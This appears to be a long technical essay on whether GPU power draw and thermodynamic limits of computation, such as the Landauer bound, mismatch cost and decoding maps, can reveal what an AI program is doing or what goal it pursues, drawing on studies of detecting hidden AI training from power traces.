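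Energy per token depends much more on the model's size and how it runs than on the data. *Position* (2026), a paper on measuring language models by the energy they need to produce text, gathers figures for models with about 65 billion weights running on an H100. These models use about 3.5 joules per token with 16-bit weights and about 1.2 joules with 4-bit weights. The figures come from studies with different set-ups, so the ratio between them is rough.

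*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates much lower values of 0.45 joules per token read and 0.37 joules per token written for a model with 120 billion weights. At those rates, a 500-token question and a 500-token answer would take about 410 joules, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for 41 seconds. The estimate treats arithmetic as the main use of energy, which may be one reason it is so low for such a large model. It also depends on no property of the model except its number of weights, so a helpful model and a harmful one of the same size get the same figure.

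The energy a request uses also depends on the length of the answer. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) divides this energy between processing the prompt and generating the answer. Processing the prompt takes the same energy however long the answer is, so a longer answer can lower the energy per token while raising the total.

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. At 3.5 joules per token, 2,000 tokens use about 7,000 joules, whether the model is reasoning or repeating itself. Longer deliberation does use more energy, but a measurement of energy alone can't distinguish it from repetition.

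### What power draw can reveal

Power draw carries some information about what a computer is doing. Governments might want to use it to check that a data centre isn't training AI models in breach of an agreement, and several studies in 2026 tested whether this could work.

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes some text. In the backward pass, the computer works out how each weight should change, and in the optimizer update it changes the weights. Inference, which means running a model that has already been trained, needs only the forward pass.

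Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces from seventeen language models and twenty-five other workloads, including an idle card. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when power briefly drops, probably because the update's speed depends more on the memory than on the arithmetic circuits. The classifier relied mostly on the frequencies in the signal, not on how much power the card drew. All the traces came from one card, so other cards might give different results.

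In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted a model only to recordings of idling and inference, and it flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches of training as something else. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chip's own sensors instead of an outside probe, and studied 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated to machine learning.

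The power drawn by a whole data centre may also have a recognisable rhythm. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), chips that train an AI model together alternate about once a second between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The paper's prediction of what an outside meter would record comes from modelling a data centre, not measuring one.

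All of these methods identify the kind of work a computer is doing. A model learning to give good medical advice and one learning to give dangerous advice go through the same forward passes, backward passes and optimizer updates, and can do so with the same timing.

### Watts and goals

Power use can change a great deal while a program's function stays the same. In *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025) ran ten programs that do the same mathematical job, multiplying matrices, on a V100 at a fixed clock frequency. The simplest program mostly drew between 50 and 125 watts, and more optimised ones drew between 100 and 200. Rounding a language model's weights from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cuts its energy use by two-thirds and changes its answers slightly, but it would be odd to say that the model had also lost two-thirds of its goals.

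Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, moves the weights without changing the function the network computes. Gregersen and colleagues suggest choosing an order that draws less power, although they haven't measured the savings.

The goal can also change while the power stays almost the same. Suppose a chess program uses a neural network to score each possible move, then plays the one with the highest score. Reversing the sign of every number in the network's last layer reverses the ranking of the moves, so the program plays to lose. In the usual number formats, the sign is a single bit. Reversing it in every number doesn't change how many bits differ between one number and the next, so the wires that carry these numbers switch as often as before. The sums also change sign, which could slightly change the power some circuits use, but the rest of the network does exactly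 the same work.

When two programs share a chip, it can be hard to say how much of the heat each one produces. Vamja and colleagues ran one workload on a chip's 32-bit circuits and another on its 64-bit circuits at the same time. The chip drew much less power than they had predicted by adding the results of separate runs. The gap was smaller when both workloads used the same kind of circuit. If a chess program and a weather forecast ran side by side like this, there might be no single correct way to divide the power between them.

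Kimpson and colleagues describe the general difficulty mathematically. A workload determines a power trace, but many different workloads can produce the same trace. For instance, many operations that each use little energy can draw as much power as a few that each use a lot. The trace alone therefore can't determine the workload, let alone its purpose.

A power trace is a crude measurement, and more detailed recordings contain more information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered the architecture and even the weights of neural networks from physical signals. With the weights, one could run a copy of the model and find out what it tends to pursue. But the physical signals would then serve only to reconstruct the program, and the conclusion about goals would come from the program's behaviour. A thermodynamic criterion of agency was supposed to make studying that behaviour unnecessary.

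### An experiment that would isolate goals

Models with different goals might still consistently draw different amounts of power, in a way nobody has predicted. Bhalachandra and colleagues, Gregersen and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues varied the numbers in a multiplication. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson varied the kind of work. None of them compared models with opposite goals.

A direct test could be to fine-tune copies of one language model, which means training them a little further on new examples. Some copies would learn to negotiate the highest possible price for a used car, and others the lowest. All would have the same architecture, number format and amount of fine-tuning.

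The experimenter could make twenty copies for each goal, using different examples and different random starting conditions, because any two sets of weights might differ in power draw by a watt or two for reasons unrelated to cars. All forty should run on the same card in random order, with the clock frequency fixed and the temperature steady. Gregersen and colleagues saw shifts of up to 10 watts when they moved the same test to another virtual machine, which they attributed to small manufacturing differences between cards.

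The number of tokens also has to match, or the negotiators that write more will use more energy. In the first round, all the models would process the same prewritten conversations, so only their weights would differ. In the second round, they would write their own replies of a fixed length. A difference that appeared only in the second round might come from the wording, since sellers and buyers are likely to mention different prices.

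A classifier would then learn from the power traces of thirty copies, fifteen for each goal, and predict the goals of the other ten. If it got about five right, it would have done no better than chance, and any sign of the goal in the power would be too faint for this method to detect. If it got all ten right, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries, it would have found a pattern in the power that correlates with the goal, at least for this model and task.

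The next step would be to test whether the same classifier still works after the weights are rounded to 4 bits, or when the models negotiate over rent instead of cars. If it fails after the rounding while the models bargain as before, it probably detected a feature of the numbers rather than of the goal. If it keeps working, the chip's power use would be a useful sign of what these models are trying to do, although the experimenter would have had to tell the classifier at the start which models were the sellers.

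## The least heat a computation needs

Nearly all the heat from a graphics card depends on the card's design, but a small part doesn't. Any device that carries out the same computation on the same inputs must release at least this much heat, whether it uses silicon, relays or DNA, because the minimum follows from the second law of thermodynamics and the information the computation loses. If any thermodynamic quantity belongs to the program rather than the chip, this minimum is the obvious candidate.

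Grochow and Wolpert, in *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, trace the idea to the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing a bit has to release heat. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0, whatever it was before. If 0 and 1 were equally likely, the bit's entropy falls from 1 bit to zero. The surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy, so they must receive at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

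The least heat a computation needs depends on the probabilities of its starting states. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* that setting a bit to 0 needs no heat if the bit is certain to be 0 already, because nothing has to change.

The heat from erasing a bit isn't necessarily wasted. Condon and colleagues describe a cylinder containing one particle, which stands for 1 when it is in the top half and 0 when it is in the bottom half. A piston erases the bit by moving down until the particle must be in the bottom half. If the piston moves slowly enough, all the work can be recovered by letting it slowly back up, although the bit is then random again. If it moves fast, some of the work is lost for good, and only this lost part counts as entropy production.

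### Three parts of the heat

David Wolpert and Artemy Kolchinsky extended this reasoning to any computation on any device. Let p be the distribution of the inputs that the device actually receives, and let P be the map from inputs to outputs, so that Pp is the distribution of the outputs. Wolpert (2019), in *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics*, splits the entropy that flows out of the device into three costs:

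entropy flow = [S(p) − S(Pp)] + [D(p‖q) − D(Pp‖Pq)] + R

In surroundings at a single temperature, each bit of entropy flow is kT ln 2 of heat.

The Landauer cost, S(p) − S(Pp), is the drop in Shannon entropy from inputs to outputs. It depends only on the map P and the input distribution p.

Every device wastes least on some distribution of inputs, q, which Wolpert calls the prior. If the actual inputs have distribution p and the device applies the map P, the mismatch cost is D(p‖q) − D(Pp‖Pq). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log (p/q), which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Applying the same map to both distributions can't make them easier to tell apart, so the mismatch cost is never negative. The device's physics affects it only through q.

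R is the residual cost, which remains even when the inputs match the prior. It depends on the physical details of the device, and also on the map and the inputs. In theory a device can bring R as close to zero as one likes by working very slowly. Wolpert and colleagues give a speed limit that shows why haste is expensive. The entropy production, in nats, is at least

(Σ |p_start − p_end|)² / 2A

where A is the average number of jumps between physical states along the way. For resetting a random bit, the sum is 1. A reset that takes ten jumps therefore wastes at least 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits, and one that takes a thousand jumps can waste far less.

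### An AND gate

An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the gate discards its inputs, that it has no residual cost, and that its designer expected all four inputs equally often. Condon and colleagues show that the best such gate releases, on each input,

heat in bits = log₂ (probability of the output / probability of the input)

An AND gate gives output 0 for inputs 00, 01 and 10, so it erases log₂ 3, or 1.585, bits when it processes any of them. It erases nothing for input 11, because only that input gives output 1. Output 0 has a probability of 3/4, so the gate erases 1.189 bits on average, which corresponds to about 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at 300 kelvin. This equals the Landauer limit, since the inputs have 2 bits of entropy and the output has 0.811.

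A designer can lower the heat for one input by raising it for another. For all the inputs that share an output, the sum of 2^(−heat) can't exceed 1. In the gate above the sum is exactly 1, because each of the three inputs contributes 1/3. Lowering the heat for 00 therefore means raising it for 01 or 10, which can reduce the average heat if 00 is common. The table compares the gate with one designed for inputs in which each bit is 1 one time in ten.

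| Input | Output | Heat if designed for equally likely inputs | Heat if designed for mostly zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1.585 bits | 0.290 bits |
| 01 | 0 | 1.585 bits | 3.459 bits |
| 10 | 0 | 1.585 bits | 3.459 bits |
| 11 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

On the inputs that are mostly zeros, the specialised gate averages 0.857 bits, which is again the Landauer cost. The other gate averages 1.569 bits on the same inputs, and the difference of 0.712 bits is its mismatch cost.

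An engineer often doesn't know what inputs a gate will get. Yousef, Ansbacher and Wolpert (2026), in *Minimax entropy production for arbitrary processes*, work out which prior minimizes the worst-case entropy production. For an AND gate, this prior treats 00, 01 and 10 as equally likely. The worst case occurs when the gate always gets the same one of these three inputs. There is then no uncertainty to lose, so the Landauer cost is zero, but the gate still releases 1.585 bits, all of it mismatch cost.

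### How far chips are from the minimum

Nvidia rates its H100 at up to 700 watts and about 990 trillion 16-bit multiplications and additions a second. That comes to 0.7 picojoules per operation, or about 250 million times kT ln 2.

The comparison is slightly unfair because a multiplication loses more than one bit. Two 16-bit numbers hold at most 32 bits, so the Landauer limit for a multiplication that discards them is at most 32 kT ln 2, and the chip uses about eight million times as much. If every operation lost 32 bits, the Landauer limit for the whole chip at full speed would be about 90 microwatts of the 700 watts it uses. The 10-watt shifts that Gregersen and colleagues saw between virtual machines were over 100,000 times larger than that limit.

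Ribosomes, which build proteins by reading genetic code, come closer to Landauer's bound than chips do. Wolpert and colleagues note that they are within a factor of ten or so of it. One could calculate the minimum heat that the bound sets for a program on a current GPU, but could not pick out that heat with a power meter.

### A clock raises the minimum

Some waste is unavoidable even for an ideal device if it runs on a clock. A clocked machine repeats the same physical process at every tick, so its prior stays the same. But the distribution of its states usually changes as the computation goes on, so the prior can't match it at every tick.

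A clocked eraser is about the simplest case. At the first tick it clears a random bit, and at the second it clears the same bit again, which by then is certainly 0. A device designed only for the first tick would release 1 bit of heat at each tick, wasting the second bit, while one designed only for the second tick could not handle a 1. The best compromise is a device optimized for a bit that is 0 three times out of four. It releases 0.415 bits when it finds a 0 and 2 bits when it finds a 1, for an average total of 1.62 bits over the two ticks. The Landauer limit for the two ticks together is 1 bit, so the device wastes 0.62 bits.

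Schaefer, Ansbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthened second law for periodic processes*, prove that the best prior is always the average of the distributions at the start of each tick, written q̄. Over N ticks, the machine then wastes at least

S(p_N) − S(p₀) + N [S(q̄) − S(Pq̄)]

For the eraser this is 0 − 1 + 2 × 0.811, which is the same 0.62 bits. Over more than one tick, the bound is above zero unless the map never merges two states or the distribution never changes. The bound doesn't depend on the hardware, although possibly no real device can reach it.

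Schaefer and colleagues apply it to finite automata, simple machines that read symbols one at a time and move between a fixed set of states. One reads a binary number and tracks its remainder when divided by three. It starts in the state for remainder 0 and accepts the number if it ends there. If the digits are random, the minimum waste levels off at log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, as the number gets longer. A real device's waste would keep growing because the residual cost adds up from tick to tick.

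Programs usually take longer on some inputs than on others. *Thermodynamics of computations with absolute irreversibility, unidirectional transitions, and stochastic computation times* (Manzano, Kardeş and colleagues, 2023) derives bounds on the mismatch cost that hold even when nobody knows in advance how many ticks the computation will take.

### Gates that work separately

A computer also wastes energy because it consists of many small parts. Suppose a random bit is stored in two places, and a device erases one copy without access to the other. The computer loses no information, because the other copy remains, but the device must still release at least kT ln 2 of heat.

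The arrangement of the gates therefore affects the mismatch cost. A tree of 15 AND gates can check whether 16 bits are all 1 by combining the bits in pairs and then combining the results. Yousef and colleagues compare this tree with a single device that handles all 16 bits at once. In the worst case, the mismatch cost is 16 bits for the single device and at least 23.8 bits for the tree.

Condon and colleagues find that a chain of gates can produce much less entropy than a tree on random inputs. In a chain, each gate combines the result so far with one more bit. The tree's entropy production grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the chain's stays below a fixed limit. But the chain is slower, since for 1,024 inputs it needs 1,023 AND gates one after another, while the tree needs only ten layers.

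Condon and colleagues find similar differences in sorting. Sorting ten different numbers erases their original order, which is one of about 3.6 million possibilities, so the Landauer cost is about 21.8 bits. A standard sorting circuit, Batcher's network, compares two numbers at a time and swaps them if necessary. For long lists it wastes far more than the Landauer cost, because most of its gates work without information about how well sorted the list already is. First running the list through another network that puts nearly everything in place brings the total heat down to the same order as the Landauer cost. They also design a sorting circuit that in theory wastes nothing. All these results assume ideal gates that work infinitely slowly.

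Abeywardena and Draper (2026), in *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing*, apply the mismatch cost to a complete program, a decoder that restores bits lost in transmission. Their example code sends 4 bits as 7, and even for this small code the main program has over 4.2 million possible states. They calculate the mismatch cost under different priors, which stand for different hardware, and find that it varies for the same decoding steps. Their calculation excludes the memory.

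The minimum heat also differed depending on whether the missing bits could be restored. Abeywardena and Draper sorted the patterns of missing bits into correctable and uncorrectable ones before comparing the heat. They could not have told from the heat alone which group was the successful one, so the difference does not by itself reveal the decoder's purpose.

### Computing without losing information

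Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that useful computation doesn't have to lose information, although his colleague Landauer had thought that most of it must at nearly every step. An AND gate that keeps its inputs, for example, turns a, b and a blank bit into a, b and the answer. No two starting states lead to the same final state, so the minimum heat under Landauer's principle is zero.

A computer that kept every intermediate result would soon run out of memory. Bennett's solution works in three stages:

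1. The computer runs the program and records enough history to retrace every step.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory.
3. It runs the program backwards, which clears the history without erasing anything.

At the end, only the input and the answer remain. The computer takes a few times as many steps as before, and the history it keeps while running can take up memory proportional to the number of steps. Bennett imagined such a machine moving back and forth through its steps at random, with no energy to drive it. It would need about t² moves to get through t steps, and using a little energy to drive each step forward would speed it up.

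The old input is still in memory, though, and must be cleared before the next one can arrive. Clearing the AND gate's inputs, a and b, releases at least 1.189 bits' worth of heat if the device that clears them uses the answer, the same minimum as for the ordinary gate. If it clears each bit separately without using the answer, the minimum is 2 bits' worth. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that a full cycle, from one input to the next, must release heat even if a single run need not.

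When each input gives a different answer, Bennett's method can also remove the input by working it out from the answer. Condon and colleagues point out that this isn't practical for one-way functions, which are easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse.

### Norton's objection

The philosopher of physics John Norton doubts that anyone has proved Landauer's principle. The usual argument assigns k ln 2 more entropy to a memory cell holding a random bit than to one that certainly holds 0. In *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005), Norton objected that the random cell is also in one definite state, but we don't know which. If the cell is a particle in a cylinder divided by a partition, the particle stays in one half and doesn't move through both as a gas would. On his view, the proofs confuse our uncertainty about the particle with thermodynamic entropy.

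James Ladyman, Stuart Presnell and colleagues replied with a proof meant to avoid this step. They supposed that a machine could erase bits while releasing less heat than Landauer's minimum, and built it into a cycle that would violate the second law. Norton answered in *Waiting for Landauer* (2011) that combining the processes they allowed would produce a device that erases data without creating entropy, so their assumptions were inconsistent. Ladyman and Robertson, in *Landauer Defended* (2013), denied that the processes could be combined in this way.

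In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the bound experimentally by storing a bit in the position of a tiny bead, which a laser held in one of two places in water. As they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat fell toward kT ln 2 but not below it. This supports the bound as a statement about averages over many erasures, which is how stochastic thermodynamics uses it, but it doesn't settle the argument over what entropy is.

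Norton also objects that in a device small enough for kT ln 2 to matter, thermal fluctuations can push a step backwards. To be 20 times as likely to finish as to go back, a step has to create k ln 20 of entropy, or about 3k. That is over four times Landauer's minimum, and it applies whether or not the step loses information. Condon and colleagues cite a recent design in which the answer is likely to appear without any push, so the total entropy created need not grow in proportion to the number of steps. If Norton is right, we could learn even less about a program from the least heat it needs, because steps that lose information would produce about as much heat as steps that don't.

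### The same cost for opposite goals

The Landauer limit, the least heat a computation must release, can be calculated from a program and its inputs without knowing what the computer is made of. So this thermodynamic quantity still applies to a description of the computer at the computational level, not just the hardware level. But it measures how much information the program loses, which has little to do with what the program is for.

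If one swaps 0 and 1 in the output of an AND gate, the result is a NAND gate. The same three inputs still share an output, and the entropy of the output is still 0.811 bits, because entropy depends on the probabilities and not on their labels. The same holds for any relabelling r that gives each output a new name of its own:

S(rPp) = S(Pp) and D(rPp‖rPq) = D(Pp‖Pq)

With the same inputs and the same prior, the Landauer and mismatch costs don't change.

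The two heater programs differ by such a relabelling. Suppose the thermometer has 256 equally likely readings, 64 of them below 20 °C. Each program turns an 8-bit reading into a single bit with 0.811 bits of entropy, so both have a Landauer cost of 7.19 bits, even though only one of them keeps the room comfortable.

On an ideal chip, an observer with a sensitive enough instrument could learn a little more from the heat than this average. A reading below 20 °C shares its output with 63 others, so processing it erases 6 bits, while a reading above 20 °C shares its output with 191 others and erases 7.585 bits. From this difference, the observer could discover that the program treats 20 °C as a dividing line, which matters for its goal. But the jump is the same under both programs, so the observer couldn't tell whether the program was seeking 20 °C or avoiding it.

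Real AND and NAND gates aren't perfectly symmetric. On most chips an AND gate is a NAND gate followed by an inverter, so it has six transistors instead of four and gives off more heat. The extra heat is beyond the minimum the computation needs, and it would be odd to conclude from it that AND has a stronger purpose than NAND.

The two programs' minimum heat can also differ in a real room, where they receive different readings, because overwriting a bit that never changes need not release any heat. But a program that read an outdoor thermometer on a mild day and controlled nothing would also produce a varying bit, as the original heater program does.

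A higher Landauer minimum also doesn't indicate that a program is more goal-directed. A program that ignores the thermometer and always sends 0 loses all 8 bits, more than either heater program. A chess program converted by Bennett's method plays the same moves, but its Landauer minimum for a single run drops to zero.

The automaton that checks for multiples of three also has an opposite that accepts every number except those multiples. The two have the same states and transitions and differ only in which final states count as a yes. The map P doesn't include that choice, so the bound of Schaefer and colleagues is identical for both.

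These calculations assume we already know which physical states represent 0 and which represent 1. Condon and colleagues also assume that every logical state has the same energy and the same number of microstates. If 1 had twice as many microstates as 0, writing a 1 would release one bit less heat than writing a 0, and the two heater programs could differ after all. The difference would disappear when the chip reset the bit to 0 for the next reading.

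## From physical states to program states

A wire has a voltage, but whether it stands for 0 or 1 depends on a rule that assigns bits to voltages. Wolpert and Korbel (2025) call this rule the decoding map in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* Engineers choose the map before they build the chip. Nobody has chosen one for a brain or an ant colony, so a scientist has to infer or impose it. Any criterion of agency that refers to program states relies on such a map, so it matters how far physics constrains the choice of map.

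### Voltages that count as bits

Suppose a chip runs at 0.8 volts, its gates read any input below 0.25 volts as 0 and any input above 0.55 volts as 1, and every gate drives its output to within 0.05 volts of either 0 or 0.8 volts. If electrical noise pushes a 0 up to 0.2 volts, the next gate still responds as it would to a clean 0, and its output is clean again, so noise doesn't build up from gate to gate. Voltages between 0.25 and 0.55 don't stand for any bit. A wire's voltage crosses this band whenever the wire switches, but the clock gives it time to settle before the chip's storage circuits sample it.

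Memory needs more protection, because a bit may have to last for hours and a stray particle of radiation can flip it. The simplest error correction stores three copies of each bit and takes the majority value. Four patterns (000, 001, 010 and 100) then stand for 0, and each includes a vast number of microstates. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, the majority will be wrong about three times in a trillion. Real memory uses codes that need fewer extra bits, typically 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data.

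Thanks to thresholds and error correction, one can predict a program's next state from its present one without knowing what the electrons are doing. Wolpert and Korbel's requirement, for one tick of the clock, is

f(φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(y))

Here y is a state of the program, and φ(y) is the set of physical states that represent it. The function f maps the chip's physical state at the start of the tick to its physical state at the end, and g is the program's rule for its next state. The chip must end the tick in some state in φ(g(y)), whichever state in φ(y) it starts from.

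Chips occasionally violate this requirement. If a program opens one row of a memory chip many thousands of times in quick succession, it can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. The flip doesn't follow from the program's own rules, so any explanation has to refer to the charges.

### When the coarser description is complete

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines software by its independence from physical detail. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. A coarse-graining that is independent of the underlying physical details in this way has closed dynamics.

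A wire with four physical states is enough to show what closure requires. Two low voltages stand for 0 and two high ones for 1. The table gives two laws that such a wire might follow. Where it lists two voltages, both are equally likely.

| Voltage now | Bit now | Next voltage of a flipping wire | Next voltage of a jittery wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.70 or 0.75 | 0.70 or 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 or 0.75 | 0.05 or 0.10 |
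| 0.70 | 1 | 0.05 or 0.10 | 0.70 or 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.05 or 0.10 | 0.05 or 0.10 |

If a system's next state depends only on its present one, a grouping of its physical states is closed when all the states in a group have the same probability of moving to any given group. Mathematicians call such a grouping strongly lumpable. The flipping wire passes this test, because a 0 always becomes a 1 and a 1 always becomes a 0, whatever the exact voltage. The jittery wire fails, because a 0 at 0.05 volts becomes a 1 and a 0 at 0.10 volts stays a 0. Its bits alone look like a series of coin tosses, although someone with a good voltmeter can predict every one of them.

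Rosas and colleagues also express closure in terms of mutual information. Let X be the detailed process and Z the coarse one. Z is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

In other words, knowing the physical details doesn't help predict the program. Suppose all four voltages are equally likely initially. For the next bit of the flipping wire, both sides equal 1 bit, while for the jittery wire the left side is 0 and the right side is 1 bit. Rosas and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to a causal one, in which every difference that matters to Z's future is reflected in Z. The causal reading holds only if X leaves out nothing relevant.

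Their version is more lenient than Wolpert and Korbel's because it allows the use of Z's whole history. Take a two-bit counter that cycles through 00, 01, 10 and 11. Its left-hand bit goes 0, 0, 1, 1. The last two values of that bit determine its next one, because each value lasts two ticks, so a 0 that follows a 1 will stay for one more tick. The present value alone isn't enough, since the next one also depends on the right-hand bit.

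Closure can also be trivial. If every physical state is labelled "1", the labels follow a perfectly reliable rule but carry no information about the system. To identify such cases, Rosas and colleagues build the simplest machine that predicts each coarse process as well as possible. The constant label needs a machine with only one state, so they class its computation as trivial. They also treat processes that differ only in their labels as the same process.

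By that standard, the outputs of the two heater programs, b and 1 − b, are copies if both programs get the same thermometer readings. Closure can therefore show that a chip is running software without showing what the software is for. The two programs can be distinguished if the coarse description also includes the room's temperature, because it has one resting point under the original program and two under the inverted one, and relabelling cannot change the number of resting points.

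### The entropy inside a logical state

Even if a program's states have closed dynamics, their entropy is only part of the chip's entropy. Let M be the chip's microstate and L its logical state. Since the microstate determines the logical state, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

S(M) = S(L) + Σ p(l) S(M | L = l)

The first part is the entropy of the logical states. The second is the average entropy within a logical state, which is the uncertainty about the atoms and electrons that remains when every bit is known.

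On a chip, the second part is far larger. A gram of silicon at room temperature has an entropy of about 0.67 joules per kelvin, or 7 × 10²² bits. That is almost 90 billion times the logical entropy of a 100-gigabyte memory with completely unknown contents. Warming the silicon by about three billionths of a degree would increase its entropy by as much as the logical entropy of that memory.

If a bit has the same inner entropy whether it is 0 or 1, the amount of inner entropy does not affect how much the total entropy falls when the bit is set to 0. Suppose the inner entropy is 100 bits for either value. If the value is random, the total entropy is 101 bits. Setting the bit to 0 lowers the total to 100 bits, so the logical and physical entropy both fall by 1 bit. The usual Landauer limit depends on the assumption that both values have equal inner entropy.

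Suppose that the inner entropy is 100 bits for 0 and 101 bits for 1. A random value then has a total entropy of 1 + 100.5 = 101.5 bits. Setting it to 0 lowers the total by 1.5 bits, while setting it to 1 lowers it by only 0.5. The logical entropy falls by 1 bit in both cases, so it doesn't match the change in total physical entropy in either. Some memory cells are built from two mirror-image halves, so their 0 and 1 should have nearly the same inner entropy. In the main memory of most computers, however, a 1 is typically a charged capacitor and a 0 an empty one, so their inner entropies may differ.

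Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow a system's states to be coarse-grained, but they then require the viability function to include the inner entropies:

V = −S(L) − Σ p(l) S(M | L = l)

This is how death lowers viability in their model of an agent looking for food. The 100 bits that death adds are the inner entropy of the state "dead", and every other state has an inner entropy of zero. They also assumed that the microstates settle into local equilibrium instantly, so each inner entropy is constant.

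Neither assumption holds for a program on a chip. When a program crashes, the silicon is no more disordered than before. The inner entropy is not constant either, because it changes with the chip's temperature. A measure that leaves out the inner entropies is sensitive to the program but is no longer the entropy of a physical object. If the measure includes them, a change in the cooling fan's speed can affect it more than everything the program does.

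### Whether a rock could run the program

The decoding map faces an older objection, associated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states and never returns to exactly the same one. Suppose someone lists the states a language model goes through while answering a question, one for each second. She can match the rock's state in the first second to the model's first state, and so on down the list. Because the rock never repeats a state, no rock state is matched to two different model states.

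*Physical Computing* (Dehghani and Caterina, 2023) describes the "simple mapping account" of computation, which requires only a map between physical and computational states, and physical transitions that mirror the computational ones. On this account almost everything computes almost anything, a view called pancomputationalism. Anyone applying a criterion of agency that referred to program states would then find the same agents in a rock as in a data centre.

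One reply is that a computer would also have to do the right thing in situations that don't arise. If the user had asked the language model a different question, the chip would have gone through different states and produced a different answer, while the rock would have gone on warming as before. Wolpert and Korbel's requirement includes this condition, since it must hold for every state y of the program, not only those that occur in one run.

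*Autonomous Physical Computation* (Dehghani, 2026) adds that the sets of physical states must be well separated and the transitions between them must be stable under noise. A passing cloud would change the rock's temperature and make the list wrong, but ordinary noise doesn't change a chip's bits.

An objector can strengthen the rock example by scratching a question onto the rock and drawing up a longer list, which gives the model's state for every possible question at every second. The rock then "responds" correctly even to questions that nobody has asked, and the scratches are very stable. But whoever draws up the list has to run the language model to do so. Wolpert and Korbel therefore rule out maps that hide a significant part of the computation. Their extreme case is a system whose starting state already encodes the final answer, which leaves nothing for the physical process to compute.

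They suggest enforcing this by limiting the time or memory used to compute the map, for instance to polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This limit is too loose for a language model, because running an ordinary one on a text also takes polynomial time, so a permitted map could perform the model's entire computation. The map would have to be much simpler than the program it reveals. The map for a chip meets this requirement, since decoding a wire only involves comparing its voltage with a threshold.

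Even very simple maps leave some choice. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if high means 1. If high means 0 and low means 1, it is an OR gate, because its output is 1 whenever either input is 1. Both readings hold for every input, and neither hides any computation in the map. Wolpert and Korbel also show that a system able to run any program can count as infinitely many machines. An observer who considers only the starting states that contain one program can describe the whole system as a machine for running that program.

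In the same way, someone could decode the inverted heater program as the original by swapping the meanings of high and low voltage on the chip's output wire. But a high voltage would still close a switch and let current flow, so the new reading wouldn't affect whether the room settles near 20 °C. Renaming the bits would therefore cause errors under a criterion that considered only symbols on the chip, but not under one that included what the symbols control.

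Dehghani also requires that in an *autonomous* physical computer, a state inside the system select the next operation. His test case is a droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath of liquid. Each bounce makes waves that fade slowly, so the surface records where the droplet has been, and the slope of the waves steers the droplet. In one experiment, researchers shifted the droplet's bounce by half a cycle relative to the waves. The droplet briefly retraced its path while its new waves cancelled the old ones. The system had written, read and erased a memory, but the researchers had triggered the erasing, so Dehghani doesn't class it as an autonomous computer. A chip meets his condition whenever a stored bit determines which instruction comes next, as happens in many programs with no obvious goal.

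### Choosing a frame

An observer makes several choices before calling something an agent, and the choice of a decoding map is one of them. Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a "reference frame" and argue that agency is always relative to one. In one of their examples, a learning program processes its observations with a neural network. One could draw the agent's boundary around the entire network and the program's random number generator, or around only the last few layers. Some quantities that researchers calculate for the agent, including its best possible policy, depend on where the boundary is.

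Whether a program is adaptive also depends on the frame. A program with a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, so it is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself must change. A language model with fixed weights is therefore adaptive in the first frame, because its answers depend on the conversation, but not in the second.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, a stronger claim than frame-dependence requires. Velocity depends on a frame too, but it isn't a matter of opinion, because physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. Researchers don't yet have such rules for agency.

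Closure limits the choice somewhat. If someone groups a chip's physical states by whether the number of 1s in its memory is odd or even, she usually can't predict the next value from the earlier ones. She can predict far better if she groups the states by the program's variables. This advantage comes from the chip's dynamics, but the observer still has to choose among the many closed descriptions.

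### One chip, many conversations

The way companies run language models makes it even harder to say where an agent begins and ends. Fetching a model's weights from memory takes a lot of energy, so a server usually batches many conversations and advances them all by one token with each fetch. Suppose fetching the weights and keeping the card running take 2 joules per step, and each conversation adds 0.02 joules. A step with 50 conversations then takes 3 joules.

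Dividing the energy equally gives each conversation 0.06 joules, but ending any one of them would save only 0.02 joules. Fifty such savings add up to 1 joule, and the batch as a whole needs the other 2 joules. A bus company can likewise adopt a rule for dividing fuel among its passengers, but no measurement of the engine will show which rule is correct.

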